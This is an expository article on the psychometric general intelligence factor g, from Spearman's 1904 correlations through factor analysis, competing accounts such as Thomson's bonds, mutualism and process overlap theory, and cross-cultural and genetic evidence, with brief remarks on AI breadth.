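# The general intelligence factor in humans and what it implies for machine intelligence

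## What Spearman found and how a general factor is computed

The general intelligence factor, or g, is a statistic computed from scores on mental tests. People who score above average on one test tend to score above average on others, and g summarizes that tendency as a single dimension. The British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904. Many writers have since taken it as evidence that intelligence is a single quantity, and some have applied that conclusion to machines.

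People use the phrase "general intelligence" for three different things. The first is Spearman's g, which concerns why some people outscore others. It is the common factor that researchers compute from the correlations among people's scores on many tests, and it describes differences within a population. The second is general learning capacity, the ability of a mind or a species to learn many unrelated things, as humans learn languages, carpentry and algebra. The third is the breadth of an AI system's performance, meaning how many kinds of task it can do and how evenly it does them.

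A population can lack a general factor even if each person in it has broad abilities. If every adult had exactly the same abilities, test scores would differ only by luck, no test would correlate with any other, and there would be no g to compute. Each adult could still learn a language or a trade. Likewise, the number of tasks one AI system can do is a fact about that system, and researchers can establish it without correlations between people.

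### The 1904 measurements

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, reported five small sets of measurements on 123 people and based most of his argument on two of them. At a village school in Berkshire, he tested three senses in the 24 oldest children, one child at a time, by asking which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker, and which of two equal-sized cartridges was heavier. A child's score was the smallest difference at which about eight answers in ten were right. To measure intelligence, he used three rankings made by other people. The school ranked the children for cleverness in class, and the two oldest children each ranked their classmates for sharpness and common sense out of school. All nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive, averaging 0.38.

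The better data came from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. Here Spearman had examination results in four subjects, a pitch test and a ranking for musical ability. ("English" meant all the lessons taught in English, such as history, geography and Scripture.) Older boys naturally stood higher in class, so he re-ranked everyone by the gap between a boy's place in school and his place in age. Musical practice sharpens pitch discrimination, so he also dropped the 11 boys who took no music lessons. That left 22 boys, and these correlations:

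| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every entry is positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it has appeared in nearly every battery of mental tests since. Spearman was more struck by the ordering. The numbers fall or stay level going down each column, with one exception (maths correlates more with music than with pitch). He called this a hierarchy and took it as a sign that all six measures depended on one common element, classics most and music least. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". Later accounts often leave out the words in brackets.

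Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, admires Spearman's paper but calls its samples of 22 boys and 24 village children very small. By modern methods, a correlation of 0.67 from 22 people has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.85, far wider than the error margins Spearman quoted. The published numbers also contain errors. *Spearman's School data*, an online re-analysis, re-entered the village figures and repeated the historian Raymond Fancher's 1985 observation that two children share sixth place for cleverness and nobody is sixteenth. Once this is corrected, most of the recalculated correlations are close to the published ones but do not match them. The correlation between pitch and light discrimination is about zero.

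Spearman's boldest claim was that whatever the senses have in common is identical to whatever the intelligences have in common. It depended on a correction he had devised for unreliable measurements. A noisy test cannot correlate strongly with anything, so he divided each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability means how well repeated measurements of the same thing agree. For the village children, this meant dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25). The several versions of the calculation gave answers between 0.96 and just above 1, from which he concluded that the two were identical. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, but an estimate can when it comes from a few children and the divisor is small, which is a reason to distrust the precision of the result.

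The correction itself was sound and is still in use. It also gave Spearman an answer to researchers who had found little or no correlation. At Columbia University, Wissler had reported an average correlation of only 0.06 between laboratory tests and students' course marks. Spearman replied that university students are a selected group, which shrinks correlations. He also objected that the Columbia staff had given each student 22 tests in 45 minutes while also recording the shape of the student's nose and ears.

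### From a correlation to a share of variance

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores move together. To get it, take each person's distance from the middle on one measure (x) and on the other (y), multiply the two, add up the products, and scale the total:

r = Σxy ÷ √(Σx² × Σy²)

Spearman used ranks for x and y instead of raw marks, which makes the result less sensitive to a few extreme scores.

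Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how much people differ. The share of variance that one measure accounts for in another is the square of their correlation, so the 0.67 correlation between French and English means that French accounts for about 45 percent of the variance in English (0.67² ≈ 0.45), not 67 percent. The other 55 percent is unrelated to French. Predicting each boy's place in English from his place in French makes the squared errors 45 percent smaller than guessing the middle place for everybody, but the typical error shrinks by only about a quarter.

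Squaring matters most for weak correlations. The village average of 0.38 between the senses and the intelligence rankings corresponds to 14 percent.

### A worked example with four tests

Spearman's idea becomes a model once it has an equation. Suppose each person's score on a test is the sum of two parts, a general part that every test shares and a specific part that belongs to that test alone (including luck). With scores in standard units:

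score on test i = λᵢ × g + specific part of test i

The number λᵢ is the factor loading, the correlation between the test and g. Its square is the share of the test's variance that g accounts for. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with each other, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

Let four tests A, B, C and D have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The six correlations follow:

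| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.56 | | |
| C | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The columns fall steadily, as they nearly did in Spearman's table. A researcher sees only these six numbers and has to work back to the loadings. Three correlations are enough for the first one. Multiply A's correlations with B and C, then divide by the correlation between B and C:

(0.56 × 0.48) ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

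The loadings of B and C each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and leave the square of A's loading. Taking the square root gives A a loading of 0.8.

Three tests can nearly always yield some set of loadings, so they do not put the model at risk. Four tests do. If one factor is behind everything, then pairing off the four tests in different ways must give the same product:

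- AB × CD = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- AC × BD = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- AD × BC = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Psychologists call the gap between two such products a tetrad difference. Here every tetrad difference is zero, as a single factor requires. In Spearman's own table, the result depends on which four measures are compared. Classics, English, pitch and music give products of 0.31, 0.34 and 0.34, which are nearly equal. The products for French, English, maths and pitch are further apart, at 0.30, 0.36 and 0.42, but with 22 boys, chance alone could produce gaps of that size.

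The share of the variance in these four tests that g accounts for is the average of the squared loadings: (0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.435, or 43.5 percent. The other 56.5 percent is specific to individual tests, even though g alone explains every correlation in the table perfectly. Writers can therefore make g look large or small by choosing which of these results to report.

### Factor analysis and principal components

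Factor analysis is the general method for working back from correlations to loadings. With real data the tetrads are never exactly zero, so a computer searches for the loadings that reproduce the observed correlations most closely. Many studies use a different technique, principal component analysis, and report the results in almost the same words. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the total variance as possible, including the specific parts and the noise, which the factor model keeps separate.

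For the four tests the two methods give:

| | Loading on the factor | Loading on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Test B | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Test C | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Test D | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Share of variance | 43.5% | 56.7% |

The variance explained has risen by 13 percentage points, although the data are the same. This inflation is greatest in batteries with few tests. Even if four tests were completely uncorrelated, the first component would still account for 25 percent of the variance, because each test contributes a quarter of the total. Readers therefore need to know the method and the number of tests to interpret a figure for "variance explained".

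The four test scores determine a person's component score exactly, but they give only an estimate of the factor score, because four scores cannot determine five unknowns (g and four specific parts). In the example, the best weighted sum of the tests correlates 0.89 with the factor.

A component describes data and need not correspond to anything real. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) reduced ten attributes of car models to two components. The leading one correlated positively with price, weight, length, horsepower and every other attribute except gas mileage, and essentially measured whether a car was bigger or smaller than average. It is a useful summary, but it does not correspond to any part of a car. Shalizi also points out that, mathematically, whenever all the correlations in a set are positive, the leading factor must have all-positive loadings. Extracting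 such a factor from mental tests therefore restates the positive manifold without explaining it, and several quite different causes could produce the same pattern.

### Thurstone's abilities and Carroll's hierarchy

Spearman's model in its strict form predicts that once g is removed, no two tests will still be correlated. Larger and more varied batteries showed that substantial correlations remain, and Shalizi regards the one-factor theory as about as thoroughly refuted as a statistical hypothesis can be. There was already a sign of this in 1904, when Spearman compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. The element common to the Latin pair correlated at 0.86, after correction, with the element common to the French pair, so about a quarter of each pair's common variance was specific to that pair. He attributed this to the tests within each pair being too alike.

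Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, developed the alternative in the 1930s, a method that allowed several factors at once. With two or more factors, a researcher can rotate them, like the axes on a map, and the new set will reproduce the correlations exactly as well as the old, so the data can't be used to decide between them. Thurstone preferred the rotation in which each test loads on as few factors as possible. From a battery of 56 tests he arrived at seven "primary mental abilities", none of them a general factor: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and inductive reasoning.

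Thurstone at first kept the factors uncorrelated, but he came to accept correlated factors because the simplest pattern of loadings often required them. Correlated factors can themselves be factor-analyzed. According to Revelle, the primary abilities are group factors, and factoring them yields a higher-order factor common to all the tests, which is Spearman's g.

A made-up example shows how both men could be looking at the same numbers. Suppose there are three abilities, verbal, spatial and numerical, with two tests each. Every test loads 0.8 on its own ability, and the abilities correlate 0.49 with one another. Two verbal tests then correlate 0.64, while a verbal and a spatial test correlate only 0.31. These correlations fail Spearman's tetrad test badly, so one factor is not enough. For the two verbal and two spatial tests, the product of the same-ability correlations is 0.41, while the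 product of the mixed correlations is 0.10. Yet a single higher factor would produce the three correlations of 0.49 between abilities if each ability loaded 0.7 on it. Each test then has an indirect loading of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 on this higher factor, g, which accounts for 31 percent of the variance in the battery.

John Carroll, an American psychologist, spent more than a decade re-analysing hundreds of published data sets by a common procedure to find out which arrangement of mental abilities best fits real data. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a review of African research on intelligence, reports that the data sets dated from 1925 to 1987 and came from 19 countries, most of them in Europe or the English-speaking world. Carroll's 1993 book set out three levels of ability, or strata. *Giftedness*, a recent critical review, counts more than 70 narrow abilities at the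 bottom, eight broad ones in the middle, and g alone at the top. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallized intelligence (knowledge and verbal skill built up by learning), memory and processing speed.

Raymond Cattell, a former student of Spearman's, had proposed fluid and crystallized intelligence, and his own student John Horn had extended the list. Test publishers now group the three men's work as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, and most major individually administered intelligence tests follow it. McGrew (2023), who worked with both Horn and Carroll, reports in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the label in 1999 for practical reasons, while one publisher was developing two competing test batteries, and that both Horn and Carroll soon regretted the impression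 it gave that they agreed. They disagreed about g, the factor at the top of the hierarchy. Horn held that it was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it probably reflected something biological, but conceded in print that nobody had shown it to be a true ability independent of the more specific ones.

McGrew also reports an analysis that he began with Carroll in 2003, a month before Carroll died, and finished in 2022. It covers 46 tests taken by 1,618 Americans aged 14 to 19. All 46 load positively on a general factor, from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 load at 0.50 or more. The highest loadings belong mostly to tests of acquired knowledge and of reasoning. McGrew concludes that the data support Carroll's view over Horn's. The tests came from a battery whose design drew on these same theories, which critics have called circular. McGrew grants this for the early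 research but points out that other batteries have since supported the broad structure. Horn accepted the correlations but disputed what they meant, so finding a large general factor in another battery does not resolve his objection.

### IQ scores and the size of g

The number of items someone gets right on an intelligence test has no natural unit, so test-makers score people by comparing them with others. They first give the test to a norm sample that matches the population. For the battery McGrew analysed, the publishers matched a sample of 8,818 people to the United States census by region, sex, race, education and occupation. Test-makers then find where a given score ranks among people of the same age and convert that rank into the position it would have on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

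A person at the 50th percentile gets an IQ of 100, one at the 84th gets 115, and one at about the 98th gets 130. Someone who outscores all but one in a thousand gets about 146. This conversion produces the bell shape of IQ scores, so the shape is not a discovery about the mind. An IQ of 130 does not mean 30 percent more intelligence than an IQ of 100, and 15 points may not represent the same amount of ability at every level, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give an AI system an IQ. The total score is still a good measure of relative standing. On the Wechsler scales, the most familiar of these tests, it correlates above 0.95 with estimates of g, so in practice an IQ closely approximates a person's position on the general factor.

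The usual estimate is that g accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in human test batteries. In a Scottish sample that took the 11 subtests of the Wechsler adult scale, the loadings ran from 0.48 for a clerical speed test to 0.83 for vocabulary, and g's share of the variance, the average squared loading, was 48 percent. Shalizi gives a wider range, from a quarter to two-thirds, and a lower typical value of around a third. Estimates vary partly because some analyses use factors and others use components, and partly because the tests differ. A modern one-factor fit to Spearman's six measures accounts for 63 percent, near the top of Shalizi's range, partly because four of the six were school examinations.

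The percentage of variance that g accounts for describes differences between people. If g accounts for 45 percent of the variance in a test battery, this does not mean that 45 percent of anyone's thinking is general, and the percentage is not defined for a single person.

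## What could make all mental tests correlate

In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi objects that positive correlations guarantee a general factor. A test that correlates positively with all the others must also correlate positively with their total score, and the leading factor is roughly a weighted total. For the same reason, positively correlated broad abilities always yield a higher factor, like the one at the top of Carroll's hierarchy.

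The algebra does not determine how large the factor is, so Shalizi ran simulations. He filled correlation tables for five imaginary tests with random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping only the tables that real data could produce. Across a thousand tables, a single factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance on average. With correlations between 0 and 0.5, it still accounted for 29 percent. Real batteries give similar figures. In Shalizi's first table, the factor accounted for 56 percent, which rose to 68 percent when he dropped the test that fitted worst. Test publishers who keep only the tests that agree with older ones would enlarge g in the same way.

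Shalizi is right about the factor, but the correlations still need an explanation. He chose positive random numbers, whereas people's scores for vocabulary and mental rotation could have turned out unrelated. Publishers' choices may explain some of the pattern, but Shalizi accepts that almost any set of tests of mental skill and knowledge will show positive correlations.

### Do different batteries find the same g?

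If g depended on which tests a battery contained, different batteries would produce different general factors. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues tested this in *Just one g* (2004) with 436 adults from a study of twins reared apart, including some of the twins' spouses and relatives. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries over a week. One battery emphasised verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, another emphasised visual patterns, and the third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

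A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five test batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. The batteries had few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. Their general factors again correlated at 0.95 or more, except in pairs that included the one from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar reasoning tasks. Those correlations went as low as 0.77, so a battery has to be reasonably varied to yield the same g as the others.

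This is a good reply to part of Shalizi's argument. He wrote that the common factors of two batteries would agree only "by sheer luck", and nothing in his random tables would make them agree. However, the near-perfect figures are for estimated factors, from which the model has removed each test's specific part and its noise, so people's actual totals on two batteries would agree less closely.

The studies establish that varied batteries pick out the same dimension of difference between people, but not what produces it. Johnson and colleagues say their result gives no information about its biological basis. Any process that affected scores on all the batteries would produce the same result, whether it involved one cause or thousands.

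### Summary or cause

The dispute involves two meanings of g, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls psychometric g and psychological g. Psychometric g is the statistic, and everyone who accepts the positive manifold accepts it. Psychological g is a single capacity in people's heads that makes the tests correlate.

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway compare the general factor to socioeconomic status. An index that combines income, education and occupation may predict a person's health very well, but nobody has a high income because of a high score on the index. In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), they apply the same reasoning to an imaginary test-taker called John. Because test scores correlate, if John has a large vocabulary, he will probably also do well at mentally rotating shapes, but it does not follow that he uses the same ability for both. In a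 later article (2019), they say that a general factor creates an "illusion of explanation", and they treat IQ as an index of several specific abilities.

g predicts school results and job performance, but this does not show whether it causes the correlations between tests or only summarizes them, since a summary can also be predictive. Four accounts of the correlations have received the most attention. In the first, g is a cause, and in the other three it is a summary.

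### One shared cause

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Later researchers proposed causes they could measure, such as the speed of basic mental operations, the capacity of working memory (holding information in mind while using it), or the quality of a brain network linking the frontal and parietal lobes.

All of these would work in much the same way. Suppose people differ in how fast they complete simple mental steps. A faster person gets further into a reasoning problem before losing track of the earlier steps, and learns more words from an hour's reading. Over the years, faster people come to do better on every test that depends on speed, and the tests that depend on it most have the highest loadings on the general factor.

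Only this account predicts that a single property, measurable in each person, would match g almost perfectly. Changing that property should also shift scores on all tests in proportion to each test's g loading.

So far, no proposed cause comes close to fully explaining g. Kovacs and Conway cite research in which the condition of the brain's white matter explained 10 percent of the variance in g. Very simple tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, correlate with IQ at less than 0.30, which is under 9 percent of the variance. These tasks also hardly correlate with one another, although each correlates with g, which is odd if they all measure the same thing. Working memory correlates more strongly with g, at 0.48 (23 percent of the variance) in one meta-analysis, and much more strongly with fluid intelligence, at 0.72 and 0.85 in two others. But working memory itself seems to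 involve several processes.

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson argues in reply that g can be a single trait in behavior even if it arises from many features of the brain. On her view, the failure to find one source in the brain does not count against g. Arthur Jensen, another leading defender of g, likewise denied that it was a mental process and looked for a property, such as speed, that affects all processes. Gottfredson's reply is coherent, but it gives up the prediction that most clearly distinguished the single-cause account. If g has many sources in the brain, its defenders need other evidence that it acts as one thing.

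### Thomson's bonds

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show in 1916 that tests can correlate in Spearman's pattern without any general cause. Suppose each of two test scores is the total of ten dice, five of which count towards both. The scores will correlate at 0.5, even though every die falls independently.

Thomson supposed that the mind contains a very large number of small independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random sample of them. Let the pool contain 10,000 elements, all equally important, and let test A use 64 percent of them and test B 49 percent. The calculation has three steps:

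- A uses 6,400 elements and B uses 4,900.
- By chance, B's sample should include 49 percent of A's elements, so the tests share 0.49 × 6,400 = 3,136.
- The correlation is the shared number divided by the square root of the product of the two totals: 3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56.

The size of the pool cancels out. If the tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the pool, the expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂). This has the same form as Spearman's rule that a correlation is the product of two loadings, with each loading now equal to the square root of a fraction. The following fractions give exactly the loadings in the earlier four-test example:

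| | Fraction of the pool | Elements used | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.64 | 6,400 | 0.8 |
| Test B | 0.49 | 4,900 | 0.7 |
| Test C | 0.36 | 3,600 | 0.6 |
| Test D | 0.25 | 2,500 | 0.5 |

All six correlations are therefore the same as before, from 0.56 for A and B down to 0.30 for C and D, and every tetrad difference is zero. Only about 282 of the 10,000 elements belong to all four tests, and none of those matters more than any other element. In this model, the g that factor analysis reports is a person's total over the whole pool.

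Shalizi tried a version with 2,766 independent abilities and 11 tests, the number in the older Wechsler adult scale. Only three of the abilities were common to all 11 tests. In scores from 1,000 simulated people, one factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance, and the data passed a standard check for having only one factor. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new samples of abilities, the average share was 29 percent.

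The model can also reproduce the agreement between batteries. The square-root rule applies to two tests from different batteries too, so if two varied batteries sample the same pool at random, their general factors will correlate at 1. According to Kovacs and Conway, later mathematical work by Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn found no statistical way to tell the bonds model from the g model.

The two models disagree about what makes a test a good measure of g. If Thomson was right, a test's g loading depends only on how many elements it draws on, so tests with high loadings should engage more of the brain than other tests, regardless of which parts.

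Critics have raised three objections to the model. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like almost the same task but correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Third, brain damage can impair one ability and spare others, whereas damage to a random pool should weaken every ability a little. Shalizi adds that the model fits a single factor too well, since real test batteries do not fit one.

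Thomson's partial answer was that the pool might be divided into sub-pools. Tests that use the same sub-pool would then correlate more strongly with each other, as real verbal tests do, and local damage could have local effects. Shalizi would also replace the bonds with specialized mental modules. These changes make the model more realistic, but they remove the simple rule that a test's loading depends only on how many elements it uses.

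### Mutualism

Abilities might also start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to grow. A child with a better memory can learn better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, turned this idea into a model by adapting equations that ecologists use for species living in the same lake. If ability i is at level xᵢ, it grows at the rate:

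dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first part describes an ability growing alone. Growth is slow at first, then speeds up, and then levels off as the ability approaches its limit Kᵢ, which depends on things like the brain tissue available for it. The number aᵢ sets the pace. The second part adds up the help from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when

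xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so an adult's ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives.

If two abilities each help the other with a strength of M = 0.2, a child whose limits are 10 and 10 ends up at 12.5 on both. A second child with limits of 14 and 10 ends up at 16.7 and 13.3, ahead of the first child on both abilities despite having a higher limit on only one. Across many children whose two limits are unrelated, the adult abilities will correlate at 0.38.

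With more abilities, much weaker help between them is enough to make them correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each under three conditions. When the limits were unrelated and the abilities did not help one another, the correlations were close to zero. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as a single shared cause would make them, the abilities also correlated at about 0.5. When the limits were unrelated but each ability helped every other with M = 0.05, the correlations were again about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted the scores well. When the help was stronger within four groups of abilities (0.08) than between groups (0.02), the result was four group factors with a general factor above them, as in real test batteries. The correlations stayed largely positive even when about a fifth of the effects were harmful.

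In this model, people can have the same g for different reasons. One person may have an exceptionally high limit for memory, another may have one for language, and a third may have no low limits.

Of the four accounts, only mutualism requires the correlations between tests to develop. They should be absent at the start of life and grow during childhood, and a child's early scores should predict later ones poorly. Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between test scores in the first three years and scores at 18, although scores after age 11 correlated highly with those at 18. But infant tests differ so much from adult tests that a single-cause theorist could explain this too.

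The main objection is that the model needs a fair amount of transfer between skills, but learning one skill seems to do little for unrelated ones. In the 16-ability simulation with unrelated limits, raising one ability's limit eventually raises each of the other fifteen abilities by a sixth as much as it raises that ability. Kovacs and Conway find such strong transfer implausible, and say mutualism also wrongly predicts correlations among adults' scores on very simple tasks. The 2006 paper partly answers the objection about transfer, since the model still works if many pairs of abilities do not affect each other, but the remaining effects then have to be larger to produce the same correlations. Kovacs and Conway suggest that mutualism explains how related skills form a broad ability, such as verbal ability, better than it explains the correlations between broad abilities.

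### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway's account builds on Thomson's. Each test item requires some processes specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, updating what is in memory, or suppressing an obvious wrong answer. Different items use different executive processes, and no single process has to be part of every test. But tests share executive processes far more often than specific ones, and this overlap produces the positive manifold. Tests with similar content also share specific processes, which is why they form clusters (Burgoyne et al., 2022).

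One of their examples is a number series that begins 2, 4, 8, with the options 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16, which is not an option. They have to suppress that answer and look for another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. The arithmetic is easy and the hard part is suppressing 16, even though the item looks like an arithmetic test.

The theory differs most from Thomson's in how the processes combine. His elements add up, so plenty of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. Kovacs and Conway use an item response model, which relates the chance of a right answer to the gap between a person's ability and the item's difficulty. For one domain, such as the verbal part of an item, the chance of success is

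P(domain) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−S), where S = Σ a(θ − b)

Here θ is the strength of one process, b is the difficulty, and a sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. Because S is a sum over the processes in the domain, a strong verbal process can make up for a weak one. But the chance of getting the whole item right is the product of the chances for its domains, so verbal strength cannot make up for an executive failure. The table gives the chance of a right answer on an item with a verbal part and an executive part:

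| | Verbal part: 50% | Verbal part: 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Executive part: 30% | 15% | 27% |
| Executive part: 90% | 45% | 81% |

Better verbal processes add 36 percentage points for someone with strong executive processes but only 12 for someone with weak ones. Among people with weak executive processes, verbal and spatial talents have little effect on scores, and most errors on both verbal and spatial tests come from the executive processes. Tests should therefore correlate more strongly in less able groups. Several studies have found this pattern, but others have not. The mutualism model can also explain the pattern, so it is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

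A more distinctive prediction is that a test's loading should depend on its executive demands, however few processes it uses in total. This would explain the digit test results that are hard to explain with Thomson's model, because repeating digits backwards requires executive processes that repeating them forwards does not. Another is that more and less able groups should differ more on working memory than on simple short-term memory.

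Critics replied that executive processes are too weakly related to intelligence to explain why all mental tests correlate. One of them, Klaus Oberauer, estimated that the two share 10 percent of their variance or less. In one study that critics cited, updating memory correlated at 0.64 with fluid intelligence, but suppressing responses and switching between tasks correlated at only 0.29 and 0.13, neither statistically significant. Kovacs and Conway concede that the two low figures are inconsistent with their theory. They point to four other studies that each used several tasks to measure control of attention and found correlations with fluid intelligence from 0.45 to 0.77. They attribute the conflict partly to how researchers measure executive processes, which is plausible but leaves a central part of the theory uncertain.

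Vocabulary tests are another problem for the theory. If it were right, reasoning tests should have the highest loadings, because they make the heaviest executive demands. Reasoning is the broad ability closest to g, but *More than just 1 g* points out that the individual tests with the highest loadings are tests of knowledge. In the study of 436 adults, the three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's matrices, a reasoning test, had a loading of 0.67. Kovacs and Conway say that the Wechsler scales favor acquired knowledge, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the three vocabulary tests belonged to the battery that emphasized visual patterns.

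### Mixtures and recent network models

These mechanisms can operate together. Kovacs and Conway allow that other factors, including mutualism and the condition of the white matter, may contribute to the positive manifold. They also note that a mutualism model in which executive processes helped all the others especially strongly would give almost the same results as their own model.

Recent work has extended the network approach. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) calls for models that explain both how thinking works and develops and why people differ. A 2019 model by Savi and colleagues treats intelligence as a growing network of connected facts and procedures. Krakauer (April 2026) describes this model as an extension of the overlap and mutualism accounts, and still presents psychological g as a possibility rather than an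 established fact.

Under the mutualism equation, different causes can produce nearly the same correlations between test scores. With 16 abilities, the correlations are about 0.5 when the abilities' limits correlate at 0.5 and there is no mutual help (M = 0), when the limits are unrelated and M = 0.05, and when the limits correlate at 0.3 and M = 0.02. A researcher with only the adults' test scores could not tell which of the three had produced them.

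## Which explanation the human evidence supports

Adults' test scores cannot distinguish between the four accounts, so researchers have turned to other populations, DNA, brain damage, and things that change people's abilities, such as training and schooling. The accounts differ most in what they predict after such a change. If g is a single cause, a change in it should change scores on every test in proportion to the test's g loading. Under mutualism, a change in one ability should spread to the others. On Thomson's account and in process overlap theory, a change should affect only the tests that use the changed elements or processes.

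### Outside Western, schooled populations

Nearly everyone goes to school in the countries that supplied most of Carroll's data. Schooling might produce a positive manifold by itself, since children who get more or better teaching should improve in many subjects at once.

Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, searched for test data from countries that were neither Western nor industrialized, and factor-analyzed each data set separately. In RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), Warne counts 97 samples from Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, with about 50,000 people in total. A single factor emerged in 71 samples. The other 26 each produced several factors, and in 23 of these, factor-analyzing those factors produced a general one. The first factor explained almost half of the variance on average, much as in Western samples,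 according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

The 71 samples are better evidence than the 23, because a second round of factor analysis will produce a general factor from any set of positively correlated factors. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, a smaller study, supports the same conclusion. In it, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive.

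A sample from a poor country can still consist of people who went to school, so these results are stronger evidence against a purely Western g than against one that schooling creates. Young children give a better test of whether schooling creates g. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) analysed the scores of 17,979 American children tested up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. At the first testing, when the children were about five and a half and had just started kindergarten, their scores already loaded on the general factor at 0.88 for mathematics, 0.81 for reading and vocabulary, 0.72 for repeating numbers backwards and 0.44 for a card-sorting task. Formal schooling can hardly have produced these loadings, though teaching by parents and preschools may have contributed.

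Finding g in two societies does not make their average scores comparable, and Warne and Burningham warn against using their study to compare them. Comparing averages requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups. The finding also does not help to choose between the four accounts, because they all predict a general factor wherever people differ and take varied tests.

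### Shared genes

de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits inferred from molecular data*, asked whether the same genes affect different tests. They used seven short tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people taking each one. From the participants' DNA they estimated genetic correlations, which measure how far the common variants that raise scores on one test also raise scores on another.

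All the genetic correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the scores themselves. A single genetic factor accounted for 58 percent of the genetic variance, while the ordinary g factor accounted for 26.5 percent of the variance in scores. Part of the gap is probably due to noise, which weakens correlations between short tests but does not weaken genetic correlations in the same way. The 58 percent is an average over very different tests:

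| Test | Share of its genetic variance due to the genetic factor |
|---|---|
| Trail-making (executive function) | 95% |
| Tower rearranging (executive function) | 73% |
| Symbol–digit substitution (processing speed) | 69% |
| Matrices (non-verbal reasoning) | 68% |
| Verbal and numerical reasoning | 51% |
| Memory for pairs | 42% |
| Reaction time | 9% |

The low loading for reaction time counts against the view that basic mental speed is the single cause of g. The high loadings of the two executive tests support process overlap theory less than they appear to, because the order depends on which tests are in the battery. When *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) added five reading and language tests to the same seven, verbal and numerical reasoning had the highest loading. The genetic factor accounted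 for 47 percent of the genetic variance in this 12-test battery. The data for the language tests came from children and young adults and the data for the Biobank tests from people over 40, which may have lowered the correlations between the two sets.

The common variants that de la Fuente and colleagues measured accounted for only about 12 percent of the differences in test scores, and the genetic factor for about 8 percent. Much genetic influence also lies outside g. *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities* (Procopio, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) pooled twin studies from 77 publications. *Specific cognitive abilities are highly heritable independent of general intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) reports that broad abilities such as processing speed were 56 percent heritable on average, and still 53 percent heritable after the researchers had statistically removed g.

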